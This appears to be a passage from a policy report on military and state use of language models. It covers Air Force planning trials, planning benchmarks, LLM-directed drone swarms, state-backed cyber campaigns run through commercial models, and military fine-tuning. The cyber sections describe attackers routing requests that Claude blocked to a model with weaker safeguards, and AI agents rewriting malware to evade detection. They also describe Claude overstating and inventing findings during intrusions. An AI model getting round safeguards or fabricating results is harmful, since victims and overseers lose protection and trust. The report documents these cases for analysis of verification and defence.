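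Supervising agents may be the harder problem. A defense intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network told Defense One that many Pentagon offices were letting people build their own agents, and that tracking how each one performs was a major challenge. If the Pentagon cannot keep an accurate list of its agents, it would struggle to provide one to a foreign inspector.

### The Air Force's planning trials

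The US Air Force has tested planning software in two-week trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second and third trials, programmers from six companies and one Air Force team wrote tools for one part of a staff's job, and military operators tried them in simulated battles.

The second trial, in July 2025, was about choosing a weapon for a known target. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the software read each new task and produced a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, said that the tools made 30 times as many recommendations as people did and made them 16 times faster, with similar error rates.

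A general on the project gave reporters a different comparison, published in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software produced 10 options in about 8 seconds and the human staff produced 3 in about 16 minutes, a 400-fold difference in options per minute. The general also said that some of the software's options would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general describes a tool that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. An operator could easily miss an error like this.

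The large number of options is a mixed benefit. Henley reports in the official Air Force article *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. No staff could check 300 solutions per problem in that time, so operators would have to trust the software's ranking. One tool's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

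In the third trial, in September 2025, the teams had to produce complete courses of action for problems such as planning an air strike or protecting a disabled ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the plans people made. The software took less than a minute, and the people took about 19 minutes.

Several features of the trial favored the software, as Ohlund acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Most of the operators had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. They worked from about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing material, under deliberate time pressure. The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, and Ohlund considered none of them ready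 for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how a staff reaches an executable plan.

The company behind the best tool had also reformatted the spreadsheets and converted the written briefings into a form its software could use. This scaffold work suggests that preparing data carefully can matter a great deal. But the Air Force did not name the companies or disclose which models they used, if any, or whether they had retrained them, so the trials are weak evidence that an unmodified commercial model is good enough.

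In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools from different companies into one process. One tool identified objects, a second matched them with weapons, and a third produced courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* quotes a captain whose team had needed up to an hour for one task and could complete five or six in that time with the software. The comparison was with the team's work a week earlier, so practice may account for part of the gain.

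A government-owned program called an orchestrator passes data among the tools. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that it also ran competing companies' software in a later trial, and that officials want to move successful tools to classified networks. This design lets the Air Force replace one part of a planning system without rebuilding the rest, so an inspector who approved the whole system might find different components in it a month later.

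### Planning with and without a scaffold

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) is the best source of evidence on named models. In this planning test, 20 commercial and open-weight models received the documents for ten invented crises. Each model had to write a mission analysis, the brief in which a staff sets out its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before anyone proposes a plan. The models received all the documents in a single prompt, had no agent loop or tools, and were not retrained for the test.

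Military planning experts wrote 1,257 items for grading the briefs. Most were points a good brief should contain, and the rest were specific mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Each item had a weight for its importance, and the main score was

$$S = \frac{\text{weight of points included} - \text{weight of mistakes made}}{\text{total weight of all points}}$$

Suppose a brief should contain three points with weights of 9, 5 and 2, and a possible mistake subtracts 9. A brief that includes the first two points and avoids the mistake scores $14/16$, or 0.88. One that includes all three points but contains the mistake scores $7/16$, or 0.44.

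The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 0.57 and got 62% of the items right. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.51, a difference within the margin of error. Across all models, briefs included 58% of the points stated in a single document but only 33% of those that required judgment. Most failures were omissions, such as a brief that mentioned "willing regional partners" when the documents named seven governments.

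It is hard to tell how far this falls short of human work, because no human planners wrote briefs for comparison. A team would need a week or more to write each one. Another AI model graded the briefs. It agreed moderately well with four trained planners, about as well as they agreed with one another.

Some of the omissions might be easy to fix. The test limited each brief to 3,000 words, and removing the limit raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 0.08 and GPT-5.4's by 0.12. More reasoning time made little consistent difference. A scaffold that asked for each part of the analysis separately and then checked for gaps might do better than removing the limit, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not test one.

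An unmodified model also keeps its developer's restrictions. A content filter cut off 9 of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 briefs, including every brief on one of the crises. A planning staff could not depend on a model that might stop partway through an emergency, so it would need to get different terms from the developer or use another model.

Hans, Ustun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios*, built a scaffold around OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o to draft part of an operations order for a US Army training exercise. One agent directed several others, each of which used retrieval to answer questions about one subject, such as the opposing forces. When the researchers described the map in words, the models confused directions and misread the terrain. The researchers compensated for this weakness by changing the model's input. They added a tool that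 drew simplified maps showing only the relevant units, obstacles and routes, and the directing agent could then reason about movement more accurately. The researchers say the design does not depend on a particular model, but it was a small proof of concept.

The most direct comparison comes from *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Zhengzhou University in China. It divided the planning of a simulated air attack among three agents. The first proposed routes, the second estimated each route's likely success and losses, and the third turned the results into timed actions for bombers and fighters. A rule-based program then checked the plan and sent back any errors for repair. The full system destroyed the enemy command center in 86% of simulated battles, compared with 72% when a language model wrote the whole plan in one step. Average aircraft losses fell from 2.28 to 1.33.

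Adding agents did not always help. Without the agent that proposed routes, the system succeeded only 65% of the time, less often than the single-step planner. The battles were much simpler than real ones, with a flat map and at most 20 seconds of simulated time. In a separate comparison against a tougher opponent, the full system succeeded 61% of the time, while four general-purpose models succeeded between 3% and 49% of the time, so the choice of model may matter at least as much as the scaffold.

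Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, on simulated battles so that it could predict the attackers' movements and control the tougher opponent. The improvement from 72% to 86% was measured in battles against an opponent that did not use this model, so the fine-tuning does not explain it. Huang and colleagues do not name the model behind the planning agents or describe any training for it. Inspecting weights might therefore reveal military training in the opponent's model but nothing comparable in the planner's.

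## Language models that give orders to drones and sensors

Huang and colleagues' planner wrote timed actions for a simulator. With different software, a language model's output can direct real drones, boats and cameras. The model turns a person's order in ordinary language into the exact commands the machines require. Several companies are developing such systems for the US military, but they have disclosed little about which models they use or how often the models get an order wrong.

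### From a spoken order to a moving vehicle

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes sample orders from a Pentagon contest. One tells a group of vehicles to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A typical system would handle it in five steps:

1. **Transcription.** Speech-recognition software turns the order into text. Breaking Defense considers voice control probably the project's biggest challenge, because AI still handles speech less well than text.
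2. **Structured task.** The scaffold gives the model the text, a list of vehicles and the commands each one accepts. The model writes a tool call:

```
{"task": "hold", "vehicles": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], "save_battery": true,
 "alert_if": {"event": "vehicle_crosses", "line": "Bravo"}}
```

3. **Checks.** Ordinary software confirms that the vehicles exist, that this user may command them, and that the task stays within limits on area, altitude and battery. It rejects anything else.
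4. **Assignment.** A planning algorithm decides which vehicle goes where, for instance by minimizing total travel time.
5. **Control.** Each vehicle's autopilot steers it, and the scaffold returns status reports to the operator and the model.

Sensors work the same way. An order to watch a pier becomes a set of camera angles and times.

Fury, a product of the California company Scout AI, follows this pattern. According to Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control*, Fury's model reads each vehicle's documentation and writes commands in the format that vehicle already accepts. Scout does not have to modify the flight controllers, so adding a new drone mainly requires adding text to the prompt.

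### Why the model does not fly the drone

A language model writes its output one small piece of text at a time. If it needs $t_0$ seconds to process the prompt and then writes $n$ pieces at a rate of $r$ per second, the delay is

$$T = t_0 + \frac{n}{r}$$

Suppose $t_0$ is half a second, $r$ is 100 pieces of text per second, and the task takes 150 pieces. The command is ready after 2 seconds, or after 12 seconds if the model first writes 1,000 pieces of reasoning.

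An autopilot on a small drone corrects the motors hundreds of times a second because a gust can upset the aircraft in a fraction of a second. If a language model takes 2 seconds to write one short command, an autopilot making 400 corrections a second will make 800 in that time, and a drone flying at 20 meters per second will travel 40 meters. That delay is acceptable for deciding which drone should search which street, but it would make stable flight impossible if the model controlled the motors.

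Jamming is another reason to leave flight to the autopilot. Under the contest guidance quoted by Breaking Defense, the software must work with intermittent connections and show operators realistically what they can still control. It may eventually have to run without the cloud. OpenAI limits its classified work to cloud networks, so a team that relied on its models might need an open-weight model for a version that runs without the cloud.

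### The Pentagon's contest

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, opened a contest on January 13, 2026, with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. They offered up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". Most drones still need at least one trained operator each. DIU wants a commander to be able to direct a mixed group of drones by voice, text or touch (DIU, 2026).

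The contest has five phases and goes well beyond voice control. DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026) reports that the contest starts with software alone, then moves to real vehicles, to sharing information about targets, and finally to what the Pentagon calls "launch to termination".

The AI companies sought different roles. OpenAI joined two defense contractors that the Pentagon had selected. According to people quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), OpenAI's technology would only translate a commander's speech into digital instructions and would play no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or authorizing targets. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI expected to work on the whole project.

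Anthropic proposed that Claude translate the commander's intent and coordinate the drones, but not choose targets. NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* reports that the company thought this was consistent with its opposition to fully autonomous weapons, because a person could monitor and stop the system. Anthropic was not selected in the Pentagon's contest. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google was selected but withdrew on February 11 after an internal ethics review.

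According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, defense officials also wanted to limit generative AI to translation. But the line between translating an order and interpreting it is unclear. The Line Bravo order contains a condition, and whoever translates the order must decide what counts as a threat. The sample tool call above says "vehicle" instead of "threat", so an ambulance would trigger the alert. If the next phase connected that alert to a weapon, a translation error could start an attack even though the model had no authority over targets.

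The reports do not give the version of any company's model or say whether anyone retrained it. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said at the launch that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. The launch announcement does not say whether an operator would have to approve each attack.

Organizers planned for the contest to last six months. On November 19, more than ten months after the launch, a spokesman for Project Agincourt, a Pentagon program for unmanned systems, said the Pentagon would publish results when the contest was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Pentagon leaders are also setting deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare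 Command*, 2026), so the winning software may soon have a large customer.

### Scout AI's demonstration strike

In a test in central California, an operator gave a command to Scout AI's Fury system, which found a target and destroyed it with an explosive drone. According to TechSpot, a model with more than 100 billion weights planned the mission and passed parts of it to models with about 10 billion weights each, which ran on a ground vehicle and the drones.

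The large model gives the vehicles their tasks in natural language and changes the plan as the situation develops. This is a bigger role than translation and harder to check, because ordinary software can test whether a number is within a limit but cannot reliably determine whether a sentence is a sensible order.

According to Uncrewed Systems, Fury submits its mission plan for approval before acting. Scout's chief executive told NextGen Defense that the product "keeps the human at the center". The company's funding announcement (*Scout AI raises $100M Series A funding*, Intelligence Community News) describes the demonstration as a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission". These descriptions would both fit if a person approved the plan at the start and nobody approved the final attack, but it is unclear whether that happened.

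Accounts of the model differ too. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* calls the software proprietary, but WIRED reported that the base model was open-source. Both accounts could be true if Scout built proprietary software on an open model. Scout had 34 employees when it announced the funding, so it is unlikely to have trained the largest model from scratch. But its chief technology officer calls Fury a "foundation model for war" and has described data collection and training as part of its development. Scout therefore probably retrained at least some of the models, perhaps the smaller ones on the vehicles.

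### Defending against drones

OpenAI and the weapons company Anduril announced a partnership in December 2024 to help US forces detect, assess and respond to attacking drones. The aim was to help operators judge threats faster, according to Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024).

A language model could be fast enough for part of the work of defending against drones. A drone that radar detects 2 kilometers away, approaching at 40 meters per second, arrives in 50 seconds. A model that takes 2 seconds to combine the radar track with other reports would leave the operator most of that time. Other software would still have to guide an interceptor in the last second.

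In this case, Stone and Jain reported for Reuters, the companies planned to retrain the models on Anduril's library of data about drone threats and operations. An inspector with access to an accurate training record could find that data, but would not find the vehicle lists and instructions that a contest entrant might put in a prompt.

The Decoder reports that some OpenAI employees questioned whether the company could keep the technology purely defensive. Much of the work of identifying and tracking a drone is the same whether the aim is to shoot it down or follow it back to its operator. It is unclear what came of the partnership.

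### How often the orders are wrong

The Pentagon has not released the contest's results, which could provide useful error rates. Scout's successful strike does little to establish an error rate, because a system that fails half the time would still have an even chance of succeeding in a single demonstration.

Planning tests give some idea of the likely mistakes. Hans and colleagues' models confused directions on a map, and the briefs that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues graded often left out points that were in the documents. The error rate should be much lower for a one-sentence order, which is far easier to handle than many documents. But a model could still leave out a condition in the order, and that omission can matter more when a machine acts on the result.

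Suppose the model mistranslates a share $p$ of orders, automatic checks catch a share $c$ of the mistakes, and the operator catches a share $h$ of the rest. The share of orders that go wrong is

$$e = p(1-c)(1-h)$$

If $p$ is 2%, $c$ is 50% and $h$ is 80%, then $e$ is 0.2%. At that rate, a force that gave 500 orders a day would have a 63% chance of at least one undetected mistake each day.

Better limits would raise $c$, but only for mistakes that break a rule. The checks would pass the "vehicle" error above, because the command is valid. They would also pass an order sending the right drone to the wrong one of two permitted places. The operator has to catch these mistakes, and $h$ would probably fall as one person became responsible for more vehicles.

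Testing is also slow. If each order independently has a probability $e$ of being wrong, the chance of $n$ correct orders in a row is $(1-e)^n$. To be 95% confident that $e$ is below one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 orders without a mistake, under realistic noise and jamming. They would have to repeat much of this testing whenever the supplier replaced the model.

### Whether the model is part of the weapon

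One objection is that the language model only makes the controls easier to use. The ability to attack comes from older software for guidance, recognition and coordination, which would work just as well with a touchscreen.

In the first of the Pentagon's Swarm Forge experiments, on January 8, 2026, one drone led three expendable ones, which struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The defense contractor Auterion told Breaking Defense that its software coordinated the drones after a single operator had designated the targets. The narrator of the Pentagon's video gave the leading drone a larger role, saying it would "identify what needs to be hit". Neither account mentions a language model.

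OECD's *Pentagon Partners with Ukrainian Firm for AI-Driven Drone Swarm Technology* (2026) describes a collaboration between the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, the US company Powerus and the Ukrainian company Swarmer on drones that one person can control as a group. It also doesn't mention a language model. Anduril also markets software that lets one operator direct many kinds of robots.

These examples suggest that most of the gain from one operator controlling many drones comes from coordination software. According to DroneDJ, a real swarm must share information, adapt when it loses members and keep working under jamming. A language model in a distant data center cannot do any of this when it has no connection to the drones.

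The objection is weaker where the model does more than translate. If Fury's large model replans a mission as it unfolds, it does work that a staff officer would otherwise do. Ease of use can also matter militarily, because an army that no longer has to train a specialist for every few drones can use more of them. DIU could measure how much the language model contributes by having the same operators direct the same vehicles once in plain language and once through menus.

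### What a weight inspector would find

| Case | Model and training | What a person approves | Evidence in the weights or training record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in the contest | Unnamed OpenAI model; retraining undisclosed | Undisclosed | None, if the model is unmodified |
| SpaceX and xAI in the contest | Model and retraining undisclosed | Undisclosed | None, if the model is unmodified |
| Anthropic's unsuccessful bid | Claude; retraining undisclosed | A person could monitor and stop the system | None, if the model is unmodified |
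| Scout AI | Large model, reportedly open-source, and smaller ones; probably some retraining | The mission plan | Vehicle or combat data, where Scout retrained a model |
| Anduril and OpenAI | OpenAI models; retraining planned | Undisclosed | Counter-drone data, if the plan went ahead |
| Swarm Forge, first test | Auterion's software; no language model reported | The targets | No known language model to inspect |

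Even if the objection is correct, inspecting weights would not reveal the ability to attack. If that ability lies in the guidance software, an inspector of language models would be examining the wrong program, and if it lies partly in an unmodified language model, the inspector would find the same weights that a civilian customer uses.

Testing a model's abilities would not help much either, because the translation step mainly requires using written documentation to turn a request into a valid command, a skill that civilian programmers pay for.

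Traces of training would be more informative but could be ambiguous. A small model that Scout had trained to drive through a forest might resemble one for forestry or rescue robots. Traces of data on explosive strikes would be clearer evidence, but a company could keep such data out of the model by leaving the strike to conventional guidance software.

The best evidence would be in the deployed system. AI Spectrum India's *The US Defence announces 100M prize for AI orchastrator* reports that DIU asks contestants for "platform playbooks", from which the software selects actions, and for detailed logs that reviewers can examine. The playbooks and logs would show an inspector which vehicles the model could command and what it had ordered them to do, but they would also show an enemy how the swarm fights.

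## State-backed cyber operations run through commercial models

Military contractors can keep quiet about which models they use, but a hostile state's hackers have less control over what becomes public if they rent a model from a US company, because the company can record what they do. Since late 2025, AI developers have published several accounts of state-backed operations they found through such records. These accounts are the most detailed public evidence of how a hostile state's operators can build their own scaffold around an unmodified commercial model.

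### The campaign that Anthropic found in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that someone was using Claude Code, its software-writing agent, to break into organizations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said China does not support hacking. The group's roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

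The group had built a scaffold around Claude Code that split each intrusion into small technical tasks, such as mapping a network or sorting stolen files, and assigned them to several agents. The agents used standard security-testing programs, most of them open-source, which the group had connected through the Model Context Protocol. The scaffold also recorded progress against each target so that an operation could continue over several days. Most of the group's programming went into connecting existing tools rather than developing new attacks.

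People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the model worked for 1 to 4 hours, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, the model spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on review.

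Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the number and pattern of requests, which at times reached several per second, but it gives no formula. The share depends on how the work is measured. In the two sequences above, people did about 1% to 14% of the work by time but much more by importance, since they decided whom to attack and what to steal.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

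Claude's safeguards did not stop the campaign at first, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days the company traced and banned the accounts, warned affected organizations and shared information with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to analyze the large volume of records.

### Doubts about the account

Some security researchers thought Anthropic had exaggerated the incident, and some called its report "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). A consultant quoted by The Stack rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells Claude for cyber defense and its report encourages security teams to use AI.

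The most specific criticism was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that help other organizations recognize the same attacker. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without them, defenders could not tell whether they too had been victims. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, made a similar criticism to CyberScoop and added that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things".

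Anthropic's report agrees with Beaumont that the tools were ordinary. It attributes the operation's novelty to how the group combined them and how little human work was needed. If the tools were ordinary, the case is even stronger evidence that a scaffold can turn a general-purpose model to espionage, because the group needed neither a special model nor special tools.

Other researchers doubted that an AI agent could carry out a multi-step attack without human help. That objection is now much weaker, because Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google found such an attack a year later. Google's finding does not confirm Anthropic's 80–90% figure for 2025, which nobody outside the company has been able to check.

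Anthropic did publish indicators of compromise with its next major report, in September 2026. According to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026), security experts largely applauded that report, although it still gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse. Anthropic published cases that it had detected and considered notable, so they don't show how common such operations are or how many go unnoticed.

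### Later cases with links to states

Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a Russian operation with a clear military purpose. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and considers it consistent with Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out the product's design and who supplied its parts.

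GTG-20006 automated much of the routine work of espionage. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents modified the malware until the product no longer detected it. People still made each targeting decision. An earlier Microsoft report, published in July 2026, supports part of Anthropic's account. It covers one of the group's methods, which used compromised hotel Wi-Fi systems to reach guests.

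The state's role is less clear in the case of GTG-10007, a group of Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates. The group targeted about fifty organizations and continuously searched for unknown flaws in security products. Thirteen agents also collected public material on a schedule, some of it from US military websites, and other software summarized it in the style of intelligence reports. Anthropic says this collection matched state intelligence priorities. But the group carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims inside China, which is unusual for foreign espionage.

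Google has found similar activity on its own models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. A suspected Chinese group used publicly available agent software against a Japanese technology firm. The software kept a memory of the target's systems and chose its next tool based on what it had found.

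Google also saw attackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude Code that contains lessons from more than 85,000 past software flaws. The add-on puts this material into the model's input to help it find errors it might otherwise miss. An intelligence service could do the same with a secret collection of flaws. Google does not report how much the add-on improved the results.

Some of the groups in Anthropic's report also used public agent software that reproduces much of what GTG-1002 had built. A state without experienced AI programmers can therefore start from this software.

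Operators can also split a job among models from different developers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, in which case no single developer sees all of it. Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026) describes a state-funded project on a dangerous virus, intended for a military research institute. When Claude blocked the most sensitive requests, the project's software sent them to a rival model with weaker safeguards.

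The same pattern appears in conventional weapons work. According to Basu, a weapons team in northern Yemen used Claude Code to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles, with separate copies of the model writing code, doing research and checking each other's work. After a test apparently failed, the team returned to Claude within hours to look for the cause. The finished weapon might not contain any AI, so an inspector who took it apart might find no language model.

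### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Kim Yo-jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, rejected the accusation.

The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) summarizes the exchange's own investigation of a theft in which intruders used one of its internal AI tools. The operation may have begun in June. In September, a fake recruiter interviewed a Binance engineer and sent a work assignment that contained hidden malware. On October 20, the intruders used the AI tool to help them obtain a credential for installing software on Binance's systems. They later used that access to carry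 out the theft.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool had helped the intruders reach two more engineers' computers. He thought every other step was conventional and didn't require a model.

The theft is therefore weak evidence about what AI adds to an attacker's abilities, but it clearly shows why permissions matter. The tool was useful to the intruders because Binance had connected it to the company's systems. If Binance rented the underlying model, the intruders' requests would probably have appeared in the supplier's records as requests from a legitimate customer.

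An agreement covering North Korea's models or its deployed systems would not have applied, because the AI system belonged to a private company abroad. A rule against state-backed theft would have applied whatever tools the thieves used, though proving who was responsible would have been difficult, as it usually is.

### What the supplier could see and an inspector could not

Anthropic found that attackers in its 2026 cyber cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, all versions of Claude that it sells to the public. It describes the attackers adding instructions, tools, saved notes and software to coordinate the agents, all outside the model. Inspecting the model's weights could not have singled out these attackers or the Iran-linked user who tracked US naval forces.

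Limiting models' ability to find software flaws and write working attacks would have restricted both these groups and the security professionals who use the same skills to repair software.

None of the cyber cases involved Claude Fable or Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models, which have additional safeguards against hacking. The safeguards may have worked, attackers may have had less access to those models, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

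In both of Anthropic's reports, the decisive evidence came from the usage records. Long campaigns are easier to detect than short ones because each request gives the supplier another chance to notice something. If each request independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising an alarm, 100 requests would raise at least one about 10% of the time, and 5,000 requests more than 99%. The supplier's staff would still have to separate real attacks from false alarms, since legitimate security testers make many similar requests.

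Usage records can also show the wrong user. Several groups in Anthropic's 2026 report used access keys stolen from the company's customers, so their activity appeared under the customers' names. One politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Even accurate records cover only activity on the supplier's service, and using them to verify an agreement between states would raise further problems.

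### An attacker without a supplier

An attacker could avoid usage records by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The North Korean state-backed group Kimsuky may already do this. The security firm Genians says the group runs language models offline, according to The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026). The table compares the evidence an attacker would leave in each case.

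| Evidence | Model rented from a supplier | Open-weight model on the attacker's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Account and connection details | Held by the supplier, but possibly false or stolen | None |
| Prompts, tool calls and human approvals | Visible to the supplier if it keeps records | Only on the attacker's computers |
| Targets the attacker studied but did not enter | Often named in the prompts | Known only if the target noticed |
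| Malicious software and network traffic | Visible to victims and security firms | Visible to victims and security firms |
| Which model the attacker used | Known to the supplier | Usually a guess |

If GTG-1002 had used an open-weight model, some victims might still have discovered the intrusions, and their speed might have suggested automation. Investigators might also have traced the attack to China from the servers it used. But they would probably not have learned how the group divided work between people and the model or how often the model invented results. Some of the 30 or so targets might never have known that anyone had tried to break in.

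Outsiders can sometimes infer that an attacker used AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded with high confidence that criminals had used a model to find and exploit a previously unknown software flaw, although it did not think the model was Gemini. The attack code included tutorial-style explanations and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Such clues are easy to delete, and AI-written code shows only that a model helped write the program, which leaves open whether a model also ran the attack.

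Other inferences are weaker. In Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026), the analysis firm TRM Labs says that hackers appear to have used AI in two cryptocurrency thefts in April, worth almost $600 million in total. Experts pointed to a leap in the attackers' sophistication, but skilled people could also have achieved that without AI. Automated attacks may be easier to recognize while the tools are still crude. Otto reports that the tools Google studied traded stealth for speed and left many traces on victims' networks.

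The attacker's computers would hold the most revealing evidence. GTG-1002's scaffold had the model write detailed notes on each target, including the passwords it had collected and the steps it had taken, so that another operator could take over. A group using an open-weight model would probably need similar notes. Investigators who seized its computers could reconstruct the operation from those files, though the model weights on the same computers might be identical to the public download.

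## Whether military users need a specially trained model

Inspecting weights would reveal much more about armed forces if they had to retrain a model before it was useful to them. People who favor retraining point out that military vocabulary and doctrine are specialized, and that commercial models refuse some lawful military requests. They also want outputs in the exact formats that military software needs, and small models that work without a network link. Others argue that a large general model with retrieval and good instructions can do the same work, and that a retrained model soon falls behind newer general ones.

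### Military knowledge

Early military models relied on fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes TRACLM, a series of models trained on unclassified US Army doctrine that went through three generations within months. Two other models from 2024, Defense Llama from the US company Scale AI and ChatBIT from researchers with links to the Chinese military, were built on Meta's open-weight Llama models.

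*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), a project of two South Korean universities and the defense company Hanwha Systems, is the most direct recent comparison of a specially trained model with an unmodified one that uses retrieval. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, first on US military documents, then on 255,000 questions and answers drawn from doctrine and defense news, and finally on pairs of better and worse answers. They left the standard Qwen3-8B unchanged and used retrieval to add three relevant passages to each prompt.

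| Model | Multiple-choice questions correct | Written answers (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 55.2 |
| Qwen3-8B with retrieval | 80.9% | 60.4 |
| Military-trained 8B model | 86.0% | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, no military training | 78.1% | 62.8 |
| GPT-5, no military training | 92.2% | 72.3 |

Military training helped the small model more than retrieval did. On multiple-choice questions, retrieval delivered about two-fifths of the gain. But GPT-5, with no military training or retrieval, did better than either version of the small model. The test had 973 multiple-choice questions, so chance is unlikely to explain these gaps.

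The design probably understates what retrieval can do. Park and colleagues removed the passages they had based the questions on from the index to avoid giving away the answers, whereas a real staff would keep the relevant manual in its index. The researchers also trained their model on questions from the same automated process that produced the test. When they skipped the training on military documents and kept the later stages, the model's score fell only from 86.0% to 84.6%, so much of the gain may come from training on that kind of question. GPT-5 had an advantage too, because the researchers used it to discard questions with doubtful answers.

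One of the written questions concerned an argument by Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary. Qwen3-8B's answer treated his predecessor, Lloyd Austin, as the relevant official. Retrieval handles changes such as a new defense secretary more easily than training does.

*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result for fine-tuning. Their company, EdgeRunner AI, trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. They compared it with GPT-5 on questions about ground combat, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge, at three levels of reasoning effort. The fine-tuned model did significantly better in three of the 12 comparisons and significantly worse in two. The other seven differences could have been due to chance.

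Those seven ties are weak evidence that the models are equally good. The cyber test had only 142 questions, and at medium effort the fine-tuned model's error rate was 39% higher than GPT-5's, which still counted as a tie. The paper gives no scores for the original gpt-oss-20b on the military tests, so it is unclear how much the training contributed. The models were tested without retrieval, although EdgeRunner's product includes it.

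Both studies suggest that military training can help a small model catch up with a larger one. Neither fine-tuned a leading model, so they don't measure what military training would add to one.

### Small models without a network link

A unit that loses its connection to a data center needs a model that runs on its own equipment. FitzGerald and colleagues measured gpt-oss-20b at 23 tokens (short pieces of text) per second on a thin laptop and 95 on a more powerful one, which is fast enough for questions and answers. The unmodified model runs as fast as a retrained version, so working offline requires a small model but not necessarily a retrained one. Retraining is attractive because small models contain less knowledge than large ones.

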